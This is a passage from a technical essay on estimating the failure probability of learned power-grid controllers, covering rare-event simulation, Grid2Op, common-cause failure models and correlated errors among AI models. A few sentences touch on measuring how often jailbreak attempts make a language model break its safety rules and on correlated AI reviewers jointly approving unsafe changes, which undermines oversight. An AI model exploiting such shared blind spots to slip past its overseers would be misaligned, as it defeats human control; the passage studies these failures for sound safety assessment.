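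Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, warn that a version of the method with a single proposal can concentrate on one kind of failure and miss the others. Learned controllers add another difficulty because they may fail abruptly. For example, a slight change in wind might make the grid controller open a different switch, raising the final loading from 70% to 130%. The first level would discard the 70% episode as harmless, even though that slight change in wind would have caused a failure.

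*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the handwritten score with one learned from examples of success and failure. For an image classifier that misread handwritten digits, its estimates had an average error 400 to 500 times smaller than those from conventional subset simulation. For attempts to make a language model break its safety rules, its estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The method needs labelled failures, and the grid operator may not have many.

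### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely way a system could fail. Lee and Mengshoel (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances in a simulator, rewarding the search program for reaching a failure and for doing so through likely events. They applied the method to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system to look for the most likely routes to a near miss. They also describe a version that finds failures in one system that do not occur in another, which a grid operator could use to compare a vendor's update with the previous model.

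*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the task as finding the most probable path that ends in failure. The failure probability p is the sum of the probabilities of *all* such paths, so the largest term alone does not determine it. Suppose the search finds that the most likely overload that ends in failure has a probability of 1 in 10 million. If there are ten equally likely failures, p is 1 in a million, but if there are 100,000, p is 1 in 100. A search that finds no failures doesn't show that p is small either, since it may have missed them.

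The failures are still useful because engineers can fix them, check whether the fault tree includes their causes, and build a proposal distribution around them for importance sampling. Grid researchers already combine searching for failures with importance sampling. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes methods that find the most probable path to an extreme event, such as a cascading failure, and importance sampling that concentrates on the region around that path.

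### Grid2Op and what survival measures

Researchers usually train and test learned grid controllers in Grid2Op, an open-source framework from RTE, France's transmission operator. It keeps the demand and generation data, the power-flow solver and the controller separate. Time usually advances in five-minute steps. At each step the controller receives the state of the grid and may switch lines, rearrange connections inside substations or adjust generators. Grid2Op can take lines out for maintenance or disconnect them without warning, and it disconnects any line that stays overloaded for too long. The run ends if a customer load or generator loses its connection, the grid splits into separate parts, or the power-flow equations have no solution.

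The usual measure of success is survival, the average share of a scenario that the controller completes before the run ends. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained a controller on a test grid with 14 substations. It looks ahead by simulating sequences of actions. Over 101 28-day scenarios, it completed an average of 7,937 of 8,064 steps, or 98.43%, compared with 10.5% for a controller that did nothing.

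The 98.43% does not show how many scenarios ended in collapse. An average loss of 127 steps could mean that fewer than two scenarios in 100 collapsed at the start, or that 44 in 100 collapsed at the beginning of the last day. The reported standard deviation of 515 steps suggests that at least six in 100 collapsed. With fewer collapses, each would have to lose more steps to produce the same average, and the standard deviation would be higher.

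Even the number of collapses would not give the probability of failure on demand, because nobody has counted the overloads in these scenarios. The simulated grid is also under far more strain than one with 100 overloads a year, since it collapses within about three days if left alone. Survival is also a looser definition of success, because a controller can survive a scenario despite relieving an overload too late for the control-room staff to step in. The simulation's five-minute steps are too coarse to measure delays of a minute or two.

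The score also depends heavily on the test grid. *RL2Grid* reports that one common training method, combined with a rule to do nothing while lines are below 95% of their ratings, scored 0.99 for survival on a grid with 14 substations. The same combination scored 0.17 on a grid with 36 substations and random disconnections. Real transmission grids can have hundreds or thousands of connection points. *RL2Grid* lists other differences from real grids: the data are synthetic, outages occur at random instead of covering every possible single failure, and a rule simply disconnects overheated lines, whereas real operators try much harder to prevent overheating.

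Researchers could learn more from the runs that fail. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) note in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* that most researchers report only a controller's score. They ran each of three controllers, one of which did nothing, ten times on each of 1,662 week-long scenarios. They note that repeated runs of one scenario can end differently because the simulation includes chance events. The 49,860 runs produced about 40,000 failures, which they sorted into five groups, such as failures with many disconnected lines. They also trained a model that distinguished imminent failure from survival in 87% of cases. Predictions like these might serve as the score in subset simulation.

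Grid2Op's documentation describes it as a research testbed that nobody has tested in production, but it lets users supply recorded grid data and a more accurate solver. The grid operator could therefore load its own network, draw overloads from its own operational profile, and apply its own definition of failure. The fraction of runs that fail would then be an estimate of p, to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

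### What the simulator leaves out

Suppose a million simulated overloads give an estimate of 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of 10%. The simulator, however, cannot represent ice storms that also delay the measurements. These make up 1 in 1,000 real demands, and the controller fails on half of them. The omission adds

0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

The simulated estimate of the failure probability is about 0.0001, but the true probability is about 0.0006. The difference is five times the estimate and 50 times its standard error. The controller therefore fails about once in 17 years instead of once in 100. Another million runs would reduce the standard error but would not correct the estimate.

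A simulator can also represent a situation but get the physics wrong. In the braking test, Dietrich and colleagues worked out the safe set by assuming the car could slow at 8 metres per second squared. They then tested that set with a car that could slow at only 3 metres per second squared, and 0.845% of the supposedly safe starting conditions led to a collision.

### Checking the simulator against recorded disturbances

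Engineers can look for both kinds of error by replaying past disturbances. They start from the recorded state of the grid, apply the recorded outages and staff commands, and compare the simulated flows, voltages and delays with the measurements. They should use disturbances that the simulator was not tuned on, including those with missing data.

The mismatch matters most near the limit. Suppose that in 200 replays the difference between simulated and measured loading averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2% of the line's rating. If the differences follow a bell curve, an episode that ends at 99% in the simulator has about a 31% chance of exceeding 100% on the real grid, so the assessor can count it as 0.31 of a failure. If 1 overload in 2,000 ends at 99%, these near misses add about 0.00015, more than the whole simulated estimate. Some simulated failures just above 100% would be successes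 on the real grid, so the assessor should adjust all failures in that range in the same way.

Replays test the simulator only on actions that people took. A learned controller may choose combinations of switches that no operator has ever used, so the records contain nothing to compare with them. Engineers can check a sample of these actions in a more detailed simulator, or try the harmless ones on the real grid.

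Records are also a weak test of what the simulator omits. Ten years of records contain about 1,000 overloads, and a situation that accounts for 1 in 1,000 overloads has a 37% chance of never appearing among them. Even if the simulator can represent every recorded overload, the 95% upper bound on the share of overloads it omits is about 3 in 1,000. If the controller failed on all of the omitted overloads, those failures alone would amount to three times the target.

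Wang and colleagues use a correction that an assessor could adapt for the situations a simulator does represent. They multiply the estimated probability by precision divided by recall. Here, precision would be the fraction of simulated failures that would also be failures on the real grid, and recall the fraction of real failures that the simulator reproduces. Adding the omitted situations gives

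p ≈ simulated estimate × precision / recall + omitted share × failure probability there

With a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5, the grid controller's estimate becomes 0.0001 × 0.8 / 0.5 + 0.0005 = 0.00066. This correction replaces counting near misses, because using both would count the same errors twice.

Recall is hard to measure because it requires known failures, perhaps from earlier versions of the controller. If the simulator reproduces 5 of 10 such failures, the 95% range for recall is 0.19 to 0.81, and p could be from about 0.0006 to 0.0009. This whole range meets the target of 0.001, but it assumes that the omitted situations make up only 1 in 1,000 demands. The grid operator can rely less on this assumption by adding those situations to the simulator or excluding them from the controller's operating conditions.

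## Calculating the risk when redundant controllers share a cause

Tests and simulations can show how often one controller fails. A grid operator that installs two also needs the probability that both fail on the same overload, which can't be calculated from their separate failure rates alone. If each controller fails once in 1,000 demands, the probability that both fail is 1 in a million if they fail independently and 1 in 1,000 if they always fail on the same demands. Common-cause models narrow this range by adding one or more numbers that describe how often the controllers fail together.

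### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model divides each channel's failure probability p into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every channel, and the remaining 1 − β from causes that affect one channel alone. In the fault tree, the shared cause then has a probability of βp, and each channel's own failure has a probability of (1 − β)p. The probability that two channels both fail is

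P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

For the grid controllers, with p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, this gives

0.0001 + 0.0009² = 0.0001008

The controllers fail together about once in 10,000 demands, 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. With 100 overloads a year, they would fail together about once a century instead of once in 10,000 years.

Almost all of the result comes from βp, and adding a third channel would not change that term. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states that no amount of redundancy can reduce the failure probability below that of the common cause.

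The model is popular because it needs only one extra number, β, but β may change as the controllers improve. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, points out that shared faults may differ in kind from faults in a single channel, so making each channel more reliable may leave the shared faults in place. Suppose a vendor retrains both grid controllers until each fails once in 10,000 demands. If β were still 0.1, they would fail together about once in 100,000 demands. But if the retraining removed only the mistakes peculiar to one controller, the shared mistakes would still cause one joint failure in 10,000 demands. β would then have risen to 1, and the pair would be no safer than before.

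### Larger groups

With three or more channels, a cause may disable some of them and spare the rest. The alpha-factor model allows for this. Each alpha factor αₖ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k channels fail. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, describe the model as one of the most widely adopted. For m channels that all face the same demands,

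P(all m fail) = mαₘp / (α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ)

Suppose records of similar three-channel systems contain 100 failure events. One channel failed in 90 of them, two in 6 and all three in 4, so the alpha factors are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, all three fail together about once in 9,500, and at least two fail together once in 3,800. The second figure matters if the controllers vote, because two wrong commands can outvote a right one. A beta factor fitted only to the triple failures would miss the six double failures and underestimate how often the vote goes wrong.

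To estimate alpha factors, an analyst needs counts of failure events grouped by how many channels failed, including events in which only one did. The analyst doesn't need the number of demands, because p is estimated separately. An operator with few events of its own can combine them with generic prior distributions. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) develops these for nuclear plants.

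The shock model starts from the causes instead. A shock is an event that strains every channel at once. Some shocks are lethal, meaning that all the channels fail, and these accompany a fraction ω of demands. Others accompany a fraction μ of demands, and each channel then fails with probability ρ, independently of the others. Ignoring failures without a shock,

P(all m fail) ≈ ω + μρᵐ

Suppose lightning disturbs the measurements during 1 in 200 overloads, and each grid controller then has an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing. During another 1 in 20,000 overloads, the measurements disappear altogether and every controller fails. Two controllers fail together with probability 0.00005 + 0.005 × 0.1² = 0.0001. A third controller reduces this to 0.000055, but adding more cannot reduce it below 0.00005, the probability that the measurements disappear.

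The shock model suits causes that engineers can identify and count. But failure records omit shocks that every channel survived, so analysts who rely only on these records will underestimate μ and overestimate ρ.

### Where hardware values come from

Part 6 of IEC 61508 includes a checklist of 37 questions about defences against common-cause failure, such as physical separation, diversity and staff training. Each answer earns points, and the total determines β. For a pair of channels, the checklist gives a β of at most 0.05 for the computers and 0.1 for sensors and valves. Measured values can be higher. Littlewood cites a 1981 British study that reported hardware values between 0.07 and 0.4. In the study's example, two of three components had to work, and the system could fail at most once in 1,000 demands. To meet that target, each component could fail up to 18 times in 1,000 demands if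 failures were independent, but only 5 times under realistic values of β.

Nuclear operators and regulators also keep databases of failures. In the United States, staff at Idaho National Laboratory (INL) search plants' failure reports for common-cause events and enter them in a system that estimates the parameters, according to guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger database from nine countries that operate 202 reactors. It contains 2,197 events, and in 173 of them every redundant component failed. It also records failures of single components so that analysts can estimate alpha factors.

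Only ten of the 2,197 events involve digital control, but in five of them all the redundant components failed. The ten events occurred over 59 group-years (a group-year is one set of similar components observed for one year), or about one every six group-years, compared with one every 95 across the whole database. The difference is suggestive, but ten events are too few to estimate β, and the project's members plan to use them mainly for qualitative lessons.

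Identical copies of a model fail together on any demand that triggers a design fault, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini note in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), so β is 1 for their wrong decisions. The values above don't apply to these decisions because the IEC checklist covers only hardware failures, which coincide when something like heat, a flood or a maintenance error affects several components.

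The computers can still have a lower β. Suppose 98 of every 100 failures of a grid controller are wrong decisions and 2 are computer faults. With β at 1 for decisions and 0.05 for computers, the combined value is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.981

An assessor who applied the computers' 0.05 to everything would underestimate the probability of a joint failure by a factor of about 20.

Copies fail together less often if their inputs differ slightly. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem, which made computers that ran two copies of the same software. The pairs survived 82% of software-caused failures, because many of the failures depended on internal states that did not occur on both machines at once. In another experiment, researchers repeated failed runs with slightly altered inputs. The program failed again in 0% to 99% of the reruns, depending on the fault.

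Two copies of the grid controller might have separate sensors whose readings differ by 1% of a line's rating. This difference would help if the model fails only within a very narrow range of readings, but not if it fails whenever two particular lines are out of service. Engineers can test whether it helps by adding realistic measurement errors to the readings from overloads on which the model failed, then running the model again. The fraction of these overloads on which it fails again is an estimate of β for copies with separate sensors.

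### Why separately developed controllers still fail together

A grid operator could instead buy controllers from two developers who never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) why even these controllers should not be expected to fail independently.

Imagine all the controllers that a given development process could produce. For each situation x, the difficulty function θ(x) is the proportion of them that would fail. As before, Q(x) is the probability of meeting that situation in service. The derivation has three steps:

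1. A randomly chosen controller fails on a random demand with probability p = Σ Q(x)θ(x), the mean difficulty, written E[θ].
2. In one particular situation x, two separately developed controllers both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)². Once the situation is fixed, knowing that one failed reveals nothing about the other.
3. Averaging over all situations gives the probability that both fail on a random demand:

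P(both fail) = Σ Q(x)θ(x)² = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step uses the standard identity that a mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance. The squared mean is p², the result for independent failures. The variance, which cannot be negative, measures how much difficulty differs between situations. The controllers therefore fail independently only if every situation is equally difficult.

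Suppose 1% of overloads are hard. A controller fails on 10% of those and never on the others, so it fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all overloads. Two separately developed controllers both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of overloads. When one fails, the overload must be hard, so the other has a 10% chance of failing too. The effective β is therefore 0.1, even though the developers had only the problem in common.

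The same average can produce very different results:

| Share of overloads that are hard | Chance of failing on a hard one | One controller fails | Both fail | Effective β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

The last row could describe two models trained in the simulator that leaves out generator delays, because θ is close to 1 on the overloads where those delays matter.

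Majority voting may increase the chance of failure in the hardest situations. If 60% of possible controllers fail on some overload, the chance that at least two of three fail is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648, so a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single controller.

Experience with conventional software supports the general result. Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, report that in 1990 several mathematics programs from different companies, written in different programming languages, gave the same wrong answers. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of one program were run on a million tests. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Systems that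 combined three versions by voting were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, although some were worse than some single versions.

That spread matters because the theory predicts only the average over all possible pairs, while a grid operator buys one particular pair. In the example where 1% of overloads are hard, two controllers might fail on the same tenth of the hard ones, giving a joint failure probability of 1 in 1,000, or on entirely different tenths, giving zero.

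Littlewood and colleagues also doubt that anyone could estimate θ(x) in an ordinary software project, because it would take many versions of the program. This objection is weaker for learned controllers, because retraining a model 20 times from different random starting points costs much less than hiring 20 programming teams. If k of the 20 models fail on an overload, the fraction of pairs in which both fail is k(k − 1) / (20 × 19), which estimates θ(x)². Averaging this fraction over overloads drawn from the operational profile estimates the joint failure probability for two models from that training process. The estimate does not cover a model from another developer, whose failures may overlap more or less with these.

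### Using different development methods

Two development methods may produce controllers that struggle with different situations. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory by giving each method its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. The probability that one controller from each method fails on the same demand becomes

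P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to find the same situations hard, and negative if situations that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose that for each method 1% of overloads are hard, and its controllers fail on 10% of those:

| Hard overloads that are hard for both methods | Both fail | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000099 |
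| Half | 1 in 20,000 | 0.000049 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| None | Never | −0.000001 |

With negative covariance, the two controllers fail together less often than independent controllers would, but only by one failure in a million demands. Nearly all the benefit comes from reducing the overlap between the situations that are hard for each controller.

An analyst cannot assume the covariance is small. Littlewood and colleagues report that it was positive in data from the Knight and Leveson experiment and negative in another experiment, which they call rather contrived. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative value in a real application.

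If two methods are equally good on average, pairing a controller from each gives a lower expected joint failure probability than using two from either method. This advantage can disappear if one method is much worse. For example, if 1% of overloads are hard, and controllers from method A fail on 10% of these while those from method B fail on 30%, an A–B pair fails together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003 of overloads, compared with 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 for an A–A pair.

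For the grid operator, pairing a neural network with a conventional program that calculates the power flows and chooses an action by written rules may be more promising than adding a second neural network. The conventional program doesn't depend on training data, although it may use the same measurements and grid model. How much learned models from different developers overlap has to be measured.

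### When a controller belongs to several groups

Analysts usually put components that might fail together into a common-cause component group. In *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2022) allow any set of identical components to form such a group. Digital controllers complicate this because each may share its software with one controller and its input with another.

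Shorthill and colleagues sort the coupling factors into categories, such as inputs, functions and software designs, and form a group for every combination. A category with N coupling factors has 2ᴺ − 1 combinations, and multiplying across the categories gives the number of groups. One input, two functions and two designs give 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 groups. A component with one of the functions and one of the designs belongs to four of them. It has five basic events in the fault tree, one for each of its four groups and one for its failure from a cause of its own.

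A smaller example shows why the overlap matters. Suppose the grid operator is considering three controllers, A, B and C. All of them use the same wind forecast. A and B were trained in the same simulator, and B and C come from the same vendor, which used the same reward for both. Each fails once in 1,000 demands:

| Cause of failure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared forecast | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
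| Shared simulator | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | – |
| Shared reward | – | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Its own | 0.0007 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |

If each shared cause disables every controller it reaches, A and B fail together on about 0.0003 of demands, and so do B and C. A and C fail together on only about 0.0001, so they are the best pair. A single beta factor for all three would hide this difference. Half of B's failures have a shared cause. An assessor who set β to 0.5 for that reason would estimate that all three fail together on 0.0005 of demands, five times the correct figure. For nuclear assessments, the NRC warns that modelling uncertainties may lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure, and it says that guidance on choosing groups needs revision.

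Shorthill and colleagues multiply each group's total failure probability by a fraction that is larger when the design is less well defended against shared failures. They set the fraction by scoring seven areas, including testing, safety culture and the similarity of inputs, and adding the scores. It runs from about 0.0008 for the strongest defences to 0.76 for the weakest. Even 0.76 is too low for wrong decisions by copies of one model that receive identical inputs, because the copies would all make the same wrong decision. The method also lists every possible group, so experts may have to remove the implausible ones. Shorthill and colleagues leave estimating each group's total failure probability to future work. The grid operator can use the method to find overlaps it might have missed, but it needs other evidence to estimate the probabilities.

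### Choosing beta without data

An assessor who has no data on joint failures should start with β = 1 for wrong decisions. The second controller then gets no credit for preventing them. The table shows how much depends on β in the grid example, with each controller failing once in 1,000 demands and the staff failing in one in ten of the remaining cases:

| β | Both controllers fail | Uncontrolled outages |
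|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,100 years |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 990 years |
| 0.3 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 330 years |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 years |

Even with β = 1, the pair meets the target of one outage in 100 years, because either controller would meet it alone. The choice of β becomes critical if the grid operator uses redundancy to make up for weaker controllers. Suppose tests show only that each controller fails at most once in 100 demands, which takes 299 demands without a failure instead of 2,995. For the pair to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, β must be below about 0.09. An assessor cannot use a hardware checklist to show that β is that low. The grid operator could test the pair as a single system, but this would take 2,995 demands without a joint failure, so adding the second controller would not shorten the testing.

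When β is uncertain, the calculation should use the average of its plausible values, weighted by their probabilities. An assessor who gives β an 80% chance of being 0.1 and a 20% chance of being 1 should use 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. Using the most likely value, 0.1, would understate the risk by a factor of almost three.

An assessor can bound the probability that both controllers fail without choosing a value for β. The two cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, so the lower of their individual failure probabilities is always an upper bound. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that regulators also set a lower bound, called a claim limit, and not accept any claim of a joint failure probability below it. To calculate the limit, the assessor divides the demands into categories, multiplies the two controllers' failure probabilities within each, and averages the products,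 weighted by how common each category is.

Suppose two grid controllers both have the failure fractions found in the earlier tests: none with all other lines in service, 0.002 with one line out and 0.02 in storms. The claim limit is

(0.90 × 0²) + (0.09 × 0.002²) + (0.01 × 0.02²) = 0.0000044

Multiplying the overall failure probabilities would give 0.00038² = 0.00000014, about 30 times lower than 0.0000044. The joint failure probability should lie between 0.0000044 and 0.00038, which corresponds to a β between about 0.01 and 1. The lower limit assumes that failures within each category are either independent or positively correlated. They would be positively correlated if some storms in a category were harder to handle than others.

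To narrow the range, engineers can collect overloads that one controller failed to handle and run the other controller on them. If the second controller handles all of 29 independently sampled failures of the first, β is below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The failures must come from the operational profile or be weighted to correct for the difference. At one failure in 1,000 demands, finding 29 takes about 29,000 runs of the first controller, which is practical in a simulator.

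Situations missing from the simulator can also raise β. In the earlier ice-storm example, the simulated failure probability was 0.0001. The omitted storms made up 1 in 1,000 demands, and the controller failed on half of them. With β at 0.1, the simulated situations add only 0.00001 to the probability that two such controllers fail together. The ice storms add 0.00025 if the controllers fail independently within them, and 0.0005 if they fail on the same ones. The effective β is between 0.43 and 0.85.

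## How often different learned models fail on the same inputs

An assessor has to measure how often two separately developed controllers fail on the same inputs, because this rate cannot be derived from theory alone. Engineers first made such measurements on handwritten programs in the 1980s, while debating whether separate development makes failures independent. Researchers are now asking the same question about learned models.

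### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming, an idea from the 1970s, runs separately written versions of a program and takes a vote among their outputs. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, its leading proponent, conjectured that writing the versions separately would make similar errors unlikely. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the stricter claim that the versions fail independently.

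For one experiment, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, which differed between versions so that the screening would not remove shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million inputs drawn from an operational profile that Boeing staff considered realistic. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and six never failed.

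If failures are independent, the probability that two or more versions fail on the same input is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fails and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives the expected number of such inputs as 127 out of one million. The actual number was 1,255, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

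Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the programming process was casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate, and said that their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the students who wrote the programs had already tested them before the 200-input screening, and that the critics had never tested independence. One UCLA study had counted identical faults and found a single pair among the 82 removed before acceptance. But different faults can cause failures on the same input, and many of the faults behind Knight and Leveson's joint failures looked unrelated.

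Knight and Leveson also pointed to a 20-version NASA experiment that used development methods close to the critics' own, and whose results also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Their reply is convincing because they had claimed only that failures were not independent, not that redundancy was useless. Redundancy did help in the NASA experiment, where single versions failed on an average of 0.6% of inputs and groups of three failed on 0.02%. Better development may still reduce the overlap in failures, as the critics argued, but nobody had run a controlled comparison.

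In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. They used 23 models in five agent systems, and each model wrote the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle passing through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

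Voting still reduced the mean number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence for N-version programming. However, 27 of the 48 programs never failed on their own, and 10,296 of the groups contain at least two of these, so their majority vote was always correct. Of the other 7,000 groups, only 1,548 (22%) never failed. Diversity between flawed programs therefore accounts for only these 1,548 of the 11,844 successful groups.

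### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

The programs in these experiments are conventional code, even when an AI system wrote them. The largest body of evidence on learned models comes from language models answering multiple-choice questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models and 14,042 questions, compared with 33% if each model had picked a wrong answer at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. These rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not give the probability of a joint failure. For two grid controllers, the equivalent would be the share of joint failures in which both send the same wrong command. Comparing the controllers' outputs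 would not detect those failures.

Sharing a company or basic architecture raised agreement between models by 2 to 8 percentage points. On the leaderboard with 71 models, accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues' regression implies 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A grid operator buying from two vendors could easily miss such a coupling factor.

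Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. Correcting for chance is essential for reliable systems, because two grid controllers that each fail once in 1,000 overloads would match on 99.8% of overloads even if their failures were independent. If they fail together once in 10,000 overloads, c_obs is 0.9982, c_exp is 0.998002 and k is 0.099, which is close to the effective beta factor of 0.1. The two stay close whenever failures are rare and both controllers fail equally often.

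Goel and colleagues' own measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This resembles Littlewood's warning that beta can rise as channels improve. The two studies are not fully independent evidence, because both use the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

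### Agents that share a model

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, changed the amount of sharing deliberately. Two AI agents worked in sequence on simulated retail and financial tasks, and fixed code judged whether each agent had followed its rules. The first agent always used the same model. The second used either that model, a smaller one from the same vendor or one from a different vendor, with 6,000 tasks for each:

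| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Second fails when first has failed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 92% | 784 |
| Smaller model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 97% | 131 |
| Model from another vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 87% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The ratio is 1 if the failures are independent. Using a different model cut the ratio by a factor of six or seven, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found a significant reduction in all three arrangements of agents they tried.

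The probability that both agents fail, which matters most for redundancy, changed little. It fell from 36.3% to 33.1% with the other vendor's model and rose to 38.2% with the smaller one, which failed more often overall. A second controller whose mistakes differ more from the first's can still add little protection if it fails more often.

Bhardwaj and colleagues had also predicted, before collecting the data, that changing the vendor as well as the model would reduce the association further. The data did not support this. The difference in the logarithm of the odds ratio was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. But the comparison used only one substitute model from each vendor, and the same-vendor substitute was also the weaker model, so the result is weak evidence about whether buying from a second vendor helps in general.

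Because the second agent received the first one's output, the first agent's errors may have caused some of the second's failures. But when two copies of one model worked on the same task without seeing each other's output, both still failed on 83% to 85% of the tasks on which at least one failed.

### Different models reading the same bad data

Two otherwise different models may still depend on the same measurements. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) simulated three reviewers voting on changes to computer infrastructure, where a change needed two approvals to proceed. A fault corrupted one source of evidence. When all three reviewers relied on that source, they approved 97.3% of unsafe changes if they used the same model and 96.8% if they used different models. When each reviewer had a separate source, they approved 6.7% of unsafe changes, whether they used the same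 model or different ones.

He and Yu simulated the reviewers instead of using real models, so the results follow almost entirely from their assumptions. They programmed each reviewer to fail with a fixed probability when its evidence was bad. For one type of fault that probability was 0.94, so a majority of three reviewers fails with probability 3 × 0.94² × 0.06 + 0.94³ = 0.99. The simulation therefore cannot show how often real models would notice bad evidence. He and Yu prepared 120 tasks to test this but reported no results from them.

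The method of counting shared sources is useful even without a simulation. It finds the smallest number of faults that could reach enough reviewers to decide the vote. If one data feed reaches three of five reviewers and three approvals are enough, that number is one. Adding a sixth and seventh reviewer does not raise it if three approvals are still enough.

Suppose the grid operator's state estimator is badly wrong during 1 in 5,000 overloads, and each of two different controllers fails in 94% of those cases. Even if the controllers otherwise fail independently, they fail together on at least 0.0002 × 0.94² = 0.00018 of overloads. If each controller fails on 1 in 1,000 overloads overall, the effective beta factor is about 0.18. Adding a third model would help little, but a separate set of measurements might help a lot.

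### Which kinds of diversity reduce the overlap

Experiments on image classifiers come closest to comparing the choices open to a developer. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 models, mostly by pairing a standard classifier with others of similar accuracy, and measured the share of images that exactly one model in each pair classified correctly. This share was smallest when the models differed only in their random starting point. It was progressively larger for models that differed in training settings, architecture, training objective and training dataset, in that order.

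The most different pair was a standard classifier that was wrong on 23.5% of images and a model that was wrong on 24.5%. Their combined prediction was wrong on 16.6%. If their errors had been independent, both models would have been wrong on 5.8% of images, but the combination can also be wrong when only one model is, if that model is the more confident one. The experiment does not isolate the effect of data, because the most different models tended to have both a new dataset and a new training objective.

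Splitting one dataset is a much weaker form of diversity. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) tested two copies of a network, each trained on a different half of 60,000 images. In one of three versions of the test, the copies had error rates of 0.58% and 0.44% separately and 0.43% combined. Training on the full set gave an error rate of 0.42%, so the second network mostly made up for the data the first had not seen.

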